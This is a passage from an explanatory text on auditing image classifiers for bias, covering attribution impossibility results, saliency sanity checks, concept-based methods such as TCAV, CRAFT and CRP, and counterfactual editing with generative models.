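Two models can give an input the same attribution but respond in opposite ways when that input changes. Suppose $f_1(x) = x$, while $f_2$ rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls linearly to 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. Since $x$ is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole difference, which is 1 for both models. But lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output of $f_1$ to 0.9 and raises the output of $f_2$ to 1.2.

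A score of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose a third model's output rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Its attribution at $x = 1$ is zero, as it would be for a model that ignores $x$, but lowering $x$ to 0.9 raises the output to 0.2. If $x$ were the brightness of a hospital tag, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the tag had no effect.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist very generally. Their theorem has four conditions:

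- The method is complete, with an average over the baseline if it contains more than one input.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever behaviour one chooses near $x$, the class contains models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
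- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the question is about.

Integrated Gradients is complete and linear. So is SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

The proof begins by showing that one can choose any attribution $\phi$ and any behaviour $g$ near $x$, and find a model that has both. Build a model that depends only on feature $j$. By linearity the other features do not matter, so completeness fixes the score:

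$$\Phi_j = f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(X_j)]$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. The chosen behaviour determines the first term, $f(x_j) = g(x_j)$. The second term depends on the model far from $x$, where $g$ does not constrain it, so one can adjust the model there until the baseline average equals $g(x_j) - \phi$, which makes the score exactly $\phi$.

Now suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model ignores a pixel or responds to it. Build one model of each kind with the same attribution. A rule that looks only at the attribution must treat them alike. If it returns "responds" with probability $t$, it is right about the model that responds with probability $t$ and about the model that ignores the pixel with probability $1 - t$. Taking the worst case over all the models in question gives

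$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. An auditor who ignored the map and tossed a weighted coin could do equally well. The same argument applies to whether raising a pixel would increase or decrease the output.

This result concerns guarantees and does not imply that most trained networks resemble $f_2$. Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence about more typical cases. They show that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated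 Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The image experiments are weaker evidence against attribution maps than they seem, because they tested single pixels and hardly anybody uses a heatmap to predict the effect of one pixel. However, the theorem also applies to groups of pixels.

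The theorem also suggests a different reading of an earlier argument for Integrated Gradients. In the ReLU example of Sundararajan and colleagues, the score of 1 at $x = 2$ is the better answer for someone asking what raised the output above its baseline. But lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.9 does not change the output, so the gradient of zero is right for someone asking about small changes. Much of the dispute over attribution methods seems to come from comparing answers to different questions.

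### Maps that depend too little on the model

Some maps look convincing but have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer and working back. The other trains a network on randomly assigned labels. If the map stays much the same, it can't be a good guide to what the original network learned.

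Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation sends the gradient back through the network but blocks negative values, which produces crisp pictures that people found persuasive. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as close to an edge detector, which outlines a bird whether or not the network can recognise birds.

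Methods that multiply the gradient by the image have a related weakness, because the image remains visible in the product. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and proposes a modified version that removes much of that structure. LRP also revealed the horse tag. A map can therefore contain much of the image's structure and still point to a real shortcut, but a person can't tell by looking which parts come from the network.

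Defenders reply that the test results depended partly on the photographs. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The objection is a good one, so failing the 2018 tests does not make a method useless. But the new test gave each object its own location, which is the easiest case for a map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the randomisation tests to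 networks that find objects in a scene, and reports that explanations for one such detector, EfficientDet-D0, pass.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) describes a more recent experiment on text, which looked for preferences built into the attribution methods. Kamp and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks. The labels were random, so there was nothing to learn, and the models performed at chance. The researchers then recorded which item each of six attribution methods ranked highest, across a thousand test sequences and ten training runs. If a method has no built-in preference, its top item should fall equally often at every position.

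On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient's top positions were far from evenly spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, their distance from an even spread was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where the gradient concentrated on the start of the sequence. A version of Integrated Gradients that omits the final multiplication by the input was much more even, at 0.11 and 0.16, but with ModernBERT it picked full stops more often than commas. Two standard measures of whether an explanation is faithful to the model were close to zero for all six methods, so they would not have revealed these biases.

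Some of this unevenness may be genuine, because a network trained on random labels still computes something, and its output could be more sensitive to the first item. Kamp and colleagues point out that the methods disagreed about the same networks, so the networks cannot be the only source of the unevenness. That is probably right, although two methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. The experiment used short texts, and its numbers do not carry over to images. Someone auditing an image model should still compare a map with one from a network that has learned nothing before drawing strong conclusions from it.

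### Fixing the question and then querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that explanation is hopeless. They recommend deciding first exactly what one wants to know, such as whether changing a watermark by a certain amount would change the diagnosis by more than 1%, and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For one feature, the auditor tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the auditor cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$, this test never reports a dependence that does not exist, and it detects a real one with probability

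$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. For a ten-pixel watermark in which any combination of pixels might matter, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90%.

The theorem does not apply to several uses of attribution. If a model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem does not cover LIME, Grad-CAM or covering parts of the picture, because these methods are not both complete and linear, though this does not make them reliable. Knowledge about how a network was trained might also rule out the counterexamples used in the proof.

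Most importantly for the defenders, the theorem counts only against conclusions drawn from an attribution alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps to decide what to test, then ran the tests by removing the horse tag and changing the padding. The theorem doesn't count against that procedure. Whether maps are good at suggesting what to test is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by planting known features.

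The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels varied independently, so nobody could test a mouth of several thousand pixels this way. Almost all the resulting images would also show coloured noise instead of a mouth. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed only a few runs to test the horse tag because they treated it as a single concept and changed all its pixels together. Testing lipstick this way requires some means of representing or altering lipstick itself.

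## The view that bias should be explained by concepts inside the model

A classifier may already have its own representation of lipstick. Each of its layers turns the image into a list of numbers, the *activations*, and later layers work only from those numbers. If lipstick affects the output, it must do so through the activations. Some researchers therefore look for concepts in the activations and explain a bias by how much each concept contributes to the output.

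Using concepts inside the model could avoid the problem of attributes that share pixels, because a smile and lipstick may change the activations in different ways. In a layer with 1,000 activations, each kind of change is a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, so the two can easily differ. Attributes with no region of their own in the picture, such as skin tone and blur, can also have directions.

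### A direction for lipstick

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method for testing a concept that the investigator names. They call it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find a direction for lipstick in the smile classifier, an investigator would:

1. Collect some photographs of people wearing lipstick and some random photographs. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough.
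2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer $l$. For an image $x$ these are $f_l(x)$.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This gives a flat boundary with the lipstick pictures mostly on one side.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the lipstick side, and scale it to length 1. This is the *concept vector* $v_C^l$.

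So far this shows only that the activations contain information about lipstick. The network might ignore it. To connect the concept to the output, let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns the activations at layer $l$ into a score for class $k$. The directional derivative is the rate at which that score changes as the activations move towards lipstick:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

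Suppose the layer had only two activations, the lipstick vector was (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the "smiling" score for one photograph was (0.5, −0.1). The derivative along the lipstick vector would be 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so a small step in that direction would raise the photograph's "smiling" score.

The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which the derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

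If the derivative is positive for 90 of 120 smiling faces, the score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes, so a concept that raises the model's output by a negligible amount for every face still gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead.

A linear classifier trained on any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time. A meaningless direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so its TCAV scores should average about 0.5. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the test rejected the concept "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

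Random pictures are a poor contrast for a concept like lipstick. Most of them would show no face, so the linear classifier could mostly learn to detect faces. For related concepts, such as brown and black hair, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to tell one concept from the other. For lipstick, the natural choice would be to contrast faces with and without it, although the vector could still reflect whatever else differs between the two groups, such as other makeup.

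### Gender and ethnicity in ImageNet classes

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogleNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Many results were unsurprising. For example, red mattered for identifying fire engines, and stripes for zebras.

More troublingly, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Tests with vectors for several ethnic groups confirmed an earlier finding that the class "ping-pong ball" was associated with one particular race. That signal grew stronger towards the final layer, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. Neither network had gender or race among its classes, so both had learned these concepts from photographs labelled for other purposes.

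A high score for "female" means that, for most pictures of aprons, a small move in the "female" direction would raise the apron score. The "female" score does not measure how many pictures would change label if a man instead of a woman wore the apron. The direction may also represent more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably also encoded something about suits and ties.

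They also tried the method on networks for which they could check separately whether the network relied on the caption or the picture. They wrote a caption at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network should do well only if it had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as more of the captions were wrong. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely.

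Fifty online workers answered the same question using heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result is worse for heatmaps than it may look, because the caption had its own strip at the bottom of the picture, which should be the easiest case for a map. But each worker saw only four images per task, and defenders of heatmaps recommend looking at many more.

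### Concepts extracted from the model

TCAV can test lipstick only if somebody thinks of lipstick. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extract the concepts from the network instead and leave the naming until later. They start with all the images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not it is right, since the mistakes may be the most informative part. They cut these images into crops and record the activations for each crop as one row of a matrix $A$. All the numbers in $A$ are zero or positive. Then they look for two smaller matrices, also without negative numbers, whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

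$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| A - U W^{\top} \big\|_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Because no amount can be negative, every crop is a sum of concepts with nothing subtracted, which makes the result easier to interpret. A person names each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

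Concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones that affect the output. Fel and colleagues avoid TCAV's derivative, because gradients in neural networks are noisy, and measure importance by disturbing the concepts. They multiply the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The importance of a concept is its *total Sobol index*, the share of the variation in $Y$ that would remain on average if every other concept stayed fixed:

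$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad Y = h\big((U \odot M)\,W^{\top}\big)$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ means all the random numbers except $M_i$. If the output were $3M_1 + M_2$, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. If it were $M_1 M_2$, where neither concept has an effect without the other, both would be about 0.57. The indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both. In a test on more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, and the output fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's.

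A further step traces each concept back to the pixels, producing a separate heatmap for each. Fel and colleagues' first example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 labels "shovel". An ordinary heatmap does little to explain the label. The two most influential concepts CRAFT finds are "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. The network's training images probably included no astronaut's trousers. This explanation is convincing, but people named both concepts after looking at crops, and changing the trousers in the photograph would test it better.

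When a concept lumps different things together, Fel and colleagues take the tenth of the crops where it is strongest and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer to split it into finer concepts. They showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original group or the finer one, and about three quarters of the answers favoured the finer group.

They also tested whether the explanations help people predict what a classifier will do with new images. The percentages are averages over three sessions:

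| Task | No explanation | Best attribution map | CRAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 61.6% | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Leaves that untrained people find hard to classify | 75.2% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes, with complex errors | 59.9% | 60.0% | 52.2% |

CRAFT did very well on the biased classifier, which is the task closest to an audit. On the leaves task, its advantage over the best heatmap was too small to mean much. On the fox task, people with CRAFT's explanations did worse than people with none. No method helped noticeably there, so concepts seem to work best when the bias is simple enough to put into a few words.

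### One heatmap for each channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, keeps the network's own channels as its units. It extends LRP by blocking all the relevance at a chosen layer except what passes through the channels of interest:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\; \delta_j \; R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

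The factor $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the list of choices. Without $\delta_j$ this is the ordinary LRP rule.

In the invented photograph with a "smiling" score of 0.92, a channel for upturned lips might hold 0.50 of the relevance at some layer, a channel for red lips 0.30, and the remaining channels 0.12. LRP would merge all of this into one map with a bright mouth. CRP would give one map for upturned lips that sums to 0.50 and another for red lips that sums to 0.30. Both maps could highlight the same pixels, but the developer would know that colour contributed as well as shape, provided the two channels respond to what their names suggest.

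To find out what a channel responds to, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues prefer images in which the channel contributes most to the prediction, because a channel can be very active without affecting the output. For example, the channels with the most relevance at a watermark in a photograph of a safe were most active for white strokes in general, but they contributed most to predictions when the strokes were written characters.

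Achtibat and colleagues then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without it. They also found several other biases that they had not been looking for. One of the channels also contributed to "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", and many pictures in those classes had similar watermarks that are hard to see with the naked eye.

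But the same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so deleting it to remove the watermark shortcut could damage good predictions. These other uses also make "watermark" a questionable name for the channel.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested CRP on people. They trained one classifier to use a thick black border around the image and another that did not depend on it. Groups of 25 online participants judged from explanations whether the border had affected the predictions. With CRP, they recognised 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it had not. Grad-CAM was next with 75% and 53%, and Integrated Gradients was no better than guessing. Yet participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, and those who saw CRP found its explanations the least clear. All participants knew in advance that the question was about a border,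 so the study is evidence that CRP helps people confirm a suspected bias, but provides little evidence about whether it helps them find an unknown one.

### Searching neurons with text

Looking at example images for each channel takes too long in a network with thousands of channels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automates most of this work using a second model, such as CLIP, that represents images and text in a shared space.

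1. For each neuron $k$, find the images that activate it most, usually 30, and use CRP to crop them to the part that matters. Call this set $\mathcal{E}_k$.
2. Run the crops through the CLIP-like model $\mathcal{F}$ and average the results. This gives the neuron a position in the shared space:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

3. Use CRP to measure how much the neuron contributes to each prediction.

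An auditor can now search the network with a word or a picture. The match between a neuron and a search term $t$ is the cosine similarity of their positions, minus the neuron's similarity to an empty text $\varnothing$:

$$a_k(t) = s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)$$

For an audit of one class, the auditor writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. Each neuron gets a valid score and a spurious score, which are its best matches on the two lists:

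$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{t \in \text{valid}} a_k(t), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{t \in \text{spurious}} a_k(t)$$

Ideally, every neuron that contributes to the class has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. A person inspects the neurons that match neither list. TCAV has no equivalent of this last group because it tests only the concepts on the investigator's list and doesn't examine the rest of the network.

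The method depends on each neuron having a fairly consistent meaning. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the average of its example images may fall between them and match nothing well. Dreyer and colleagues found this more often in VGG-16, an older network, than in larger and better-trained ones. The same steps would work with other units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are meant to have a single meaning each.

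### The ox, the cart and the palm tree

Dreyer and colleagues audited the ImageNet class "ox" in a version of ResNet50. Several neurons matched valid concepts, which included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. Other important neurons had matched none of the available labels in an earlier pass. When the researchers looked at the example images for these neurons, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur with oxen in the training photographs. Farmers plough with oxen, for example. The neuron for Indian people also contributed to the classes "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

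(One detail is puzzling. The number and layer given for that neuron are the same as for another that supposedly responds to long fur on green grass. Either one of the numbers is a slip or the neuron does both jobs.)

The audit then found that "ox" depended partly on neurons for Indian people, palm trees and carts. To check this, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of these things with Stable Diffusion and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two sets, so a lower AUC means a stronger shortcut. It was above 0.98 for pictures of only a person, only a palm tree or only a cart. It fell to 0.91 for pictures with all three, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five labels for more than half of them.

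The combined result is a real failure, because the network has 1,000 labels to choose from. The test is less informative for the single cues. An AUC above 0.98 shows that a palm tree alone is rarely enough to make the network treat a picture like one of an ox, but not how much the tree adds when the picture contains an animal. Measuring that would require comparing the same picture with and without the tree.

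Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 more ImageNet classes and found none in which every relevant neuron matched a valid concept. "Shovel" depended partly on snow, and "screwdriver" partly on children. This suggests that shortcuts are very common, but the standard was strict. They plotted each neuron's highest relevance on any test image, so a background feature could count against a class even if it mattered for only a few images.

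In the most troubling case, a search for "person" found a neuron for people with dark skin, which the network used to recognise steel drums. Dreyer and colleagues say a network can reasonably have specialised neurons for different groups of people. But the player's skin should not affect whether the instrument is a steel drum, so using this neuron would be a bias. They say only that it may hint at a fairness problem. That caution is reasonable, because the evidence is a label for the neuron and a relevance score, and nobody has shown how the output changes for the same drum with a different player.

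### Language-anchored decomposition

CRAFT finds concepts that affect the output, but people have to name them. SemanticLens names the network's existing neurons. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the names before looking for the corresponding directions, without retraining the classifier.

For each class, a language model writes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. Akash and colleagues then draw a small red circle at each point of a grid on the photograph and use CLIP to measure how well the marked picture matches each phrase. The results form a matrix $S$ with a row for each location and a column for each phrase. CRAFT would learn both matrices in the factorisation. Language-anchored decomposition keeps $S$ fixed and learns only the directions:

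$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| \bar{A} - S W^{\top} \big\|_F^2$$

Here $\bar{A}$ contains the classifier's activations at every location. Each column of $W$ is the pattern of activations that goes with one phrase. For a new photograph, the method keeps $W$ fixed and computes how much of each pattern is present at each location, which gives a heatmap for each phrase.

Akash and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts go back in, and deletion measures how badly it suffers as they come out. Higher is better for both:

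| Method | Objects (ImageNet): insertion | Objects: deletion | Scenes (Places365): insertion | Scenes: deletion | Eye disease: deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-anchored | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

FACE and ICE are other factorisation methods that produce unnamed concepts. The named concepts do well, so restricting which directions the method can choose reduces performance surprisingly little. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn $S$ as well, its deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The phrases therefore affect which directions the method finds, rather than only labelling them afterwards.

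FACE still has the better deletion scores for objects and scenes. Akash and colleagues explain that it can use any direction that matters to the decision, including ones that people can't interpret, and they consider the loss acceptable in exchange for named concepts. For someone looking for bias, the loss could be serious, because the part without a name may be the shortcut. Using 100 phrases instead of 25 helps, raising the deletion score on ImageNet to 0.956, but 100 concepts are too many to read for every picture.

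These scores show that the directions matter to the classifier. They do not show that the names are right. Removing the direction for "maple neck" may well stop a network from recognising an electric guitar, but the direction could stand for something that usually accompanies a maple neck. The percentage shown beside each concept also needs care. It is the concept's share of the rebuilt activations,

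$$\hat{c}_k = \frac{\|\hat{S}_{:,k}\|\,\|W_{:,k}\|}{\sum_j \|\hat{S}_{:,j}\|\,\|W_{:,j}\|}$$

where $\hat{S}$ holds the amounts found for the new photograph. The class score does not appear in this formula. A concept could have a large share and hardly affect the prediction.

The vocabulary also limits which biases the method can name. The language model's instructions allow contexts and actions as well as parts, and the published examples include "crowd in the background" for a sports scene. The language model might well propose snow for a wolf, but it would be much less likely to propose a copyright tag for a horse, because copyright tags have no obvious connection to horses.

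### Giving an expert reasons to judge

The main argument for using concepts is that they let people who know the subject judge the model's reasons. A heatmap of a mole shows a dermatologist where to look, but dermatologists can compare a list that includes "irregular border" and "sticking plaster" with what they know about cancer. Jonas Fischer of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics similarly argues in idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) that unless people understand the basis of a decision, they can't tell whether it was correct for good reasons or work out why it was wrong. His group has developed a vision model that translates each patch of an image into concepts with short labels.

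Kim and colleagues give an early example with a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. She might have recognised them under a heatmap too, but she would have had to read many heatmaps before drawing a conclusion about the whole grade. The aneurysms are a sign of the disease, so it took medical knowledge to see that the network was using them for the wrong grade.

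The melanoma audit by Dreyer and colleagues is the fullest attempt to compare a network with expert rules. Dermatologists use the "ABCDE" rule to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The researchers turned the rule into concepts such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and added known distractions, including hair, rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to search for both in a VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other lesions.

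The network had neurons for several of the proper signs, but it also relied strongly on red skin and blue plasters as evidence for "other", and slightly more on rulers for "melanoma" than for "other". A dermatologist could object to this without knowing anything about neural networks, because a plaster beside a mole does not make the mole less likely to be cancer.

Knowing the network's reasons was less useful for correcting them. Dreyer and colleagues first removed the neurons they had labelled as spurious, 40 of the 512 in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they retrained the network after discarding the photographs with these distractions and adding artificial distractions to randomly chosen photographs. Both approaches slightly improved accuracy on clean images. When they added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean test pictures, the retrained network was much less sensitive to them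 than the original. The network without the 40 neurons was still highly sensitive, and a red tint reduced its accuracy on pictures without melanoma by more than 20%.

So redness can't have affected the output only through the 40 neurons. The direction of the error is also odd, because if the network treats red skin as evidence for "other", a red tint should make it more likely to classify those pictures correctly. Perhaps the network responds differently to a tint over the whole picture than to reddened skin, or perhaps the remaining neurons respond to redness in the opposite way. The researchers did not predict this error from the list of concepts, and found it only by changing the colour of the pictures.

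## The view that only changing an attribute shows its effect

One way to test whether a smile classifier relies on lipstick is to edit the lipstick in photographs and see whether the scores change, without looking inside the network. Supporters of this approach think that only changing the lipstick can show its effect, because a concept vector for lipstick may also represent whatever usually appears with it.

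### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect*, gave the quantity that such an experiment measures a name. The *causal concept effect* is the average change in a model's output when someone switches a concept on or off:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for an image $x$, and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The $do$ operator is Pearl's notation for an intervention.

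Suppose a smile classifier gives 0.9 to every smiling face and 0.1 to every other face, and ignores lipstick. In the test photographs, 80% of the people with lipstick are smiling, compared with 40% of the people without it. The average scores are

$$\text{lipstick: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74, \qquad \text{no lipstick: } 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

The causal concept effect of lipstick is 0, even though the observed gap of 0.32 looks like a serious bias. Putting lipstick on everybody would not change who is smiling, so it would not change any score.

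Confounding can also hide a bias. A second classifier could behave like the first, except that it gives smiling faces a score of 0.5 if they wear lipstick. People with and without lipstick would then both average 0.42, so the observed gap would be zero. If half the people wear lipstick, 60% of all the people are smiling. The average score would be 0.34 if everybody wore lipstick and 0.58 if nobody did, so the causal concept effect is −0.24. An audit that compared average scores would miss this bias, although it would flag the first classifier, which ignores lipstick.

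The causal concept effect is an average, so it can hide changes that cancel out. If adding lipstick raised half of the scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, the effect would be zero even though lipstick changed the classifier's score for every face. An auditor should therefore also look at the change in each face's score.

Nobody can directly change a concept in an existing photograph. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and rebuilds them, to generate versions with and without the concept. They tested the method on data where they could also make the change exactly, and so knew the true effect. Its estimates were more accurate than those of the methods they compared it with. For lipstick on real faces, the true effect is unknown, so the estimate cannot be checked this way and its accuracy depends on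 the images the autoencoder generates.

### Editing faces with a GAN

In an early example with real photographs, Denton and colleagues audited a smile classifier. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers, the *latent code*, into an image, while the *discriminator* learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training on CelebA, the generator could turn 128 numbers into a fairly realistic face.

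To find out which change to the code adds makeup, Denton and colleagues trained an encoder that estimates a photograph's code. They encoded 800 photographs with heavy makeup and 800 without, then found a direction that separates the two sets of codes, the way TCAV finds a concept vector. Unlike a TCAV concept vector, this direction lies in the generator's latent space, so moving along it produces a new picture. Makeup and smiling often occur together in CelebA, so the researchers made smiles equally common in both sets. Otherwise the makeup direction might also have added a smile.

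They then measured how much the classifier's score changes on average when one moves a random code $z$ along the direction $d$:

$$S(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

where $G$ is the generator and $f$ the smile classifier. They also counted how often the label flipped from "not smiling" to "smiling" and the other way round.

The classifier responded to several attributes that have nothing to do with smiling. Denton and colleagues show faces whose label flipped when they changed attributes such as age, hair colour, stubble and makeup, although they thought the mouth looked much the same. They plot the average effects as curves without giving figures. The scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and changed more for faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. The effect of an attribute therefore depends partly on which faces an auditor tests,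 and a classifier could look almost unbiased on broad grins but quite biased on faint smiles.

This is stronger evidence of reliance than the classifier's error rates, because each comparison is between two versions of one face. A large $S(d)$ could still mean that the edit changed something besides the intended attribute.

### Pale skin and the label "attractive"

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, object that such edits ignore how attributes affect each other. If a person were older, their hair would probably be greyer, so a realistic picture of the same person at an older age should usually include grey hair. They add a *structural causal model*, which consists of a graph of what causes what and an equation for each attribute. To produce a counterfactual image, their method:

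1. Encodes the photograph, to capture everything about it that the listed attributes do not describe.
2. Sets the chosen attribute to its new value, and uses the equations to update any attributes that depend on it.
3. Generates an image from the encoding and the updated attributes.

Dash and colleagues used this method to audit a classifier that labels CelebA faces "attractive" or "not attractive". They took 10,000 test images, changed hair colour, skin colour or fringe, and compared the labels before and after. Since the generator does not reproduce a photograph perfectly, they used its unedited reconstruction as the "before" picture. Their measure of bias is the probability that an edit changes the label to "attractive", minus the probability that it changes the label the other way:

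| Edit | Labels that changed | Changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
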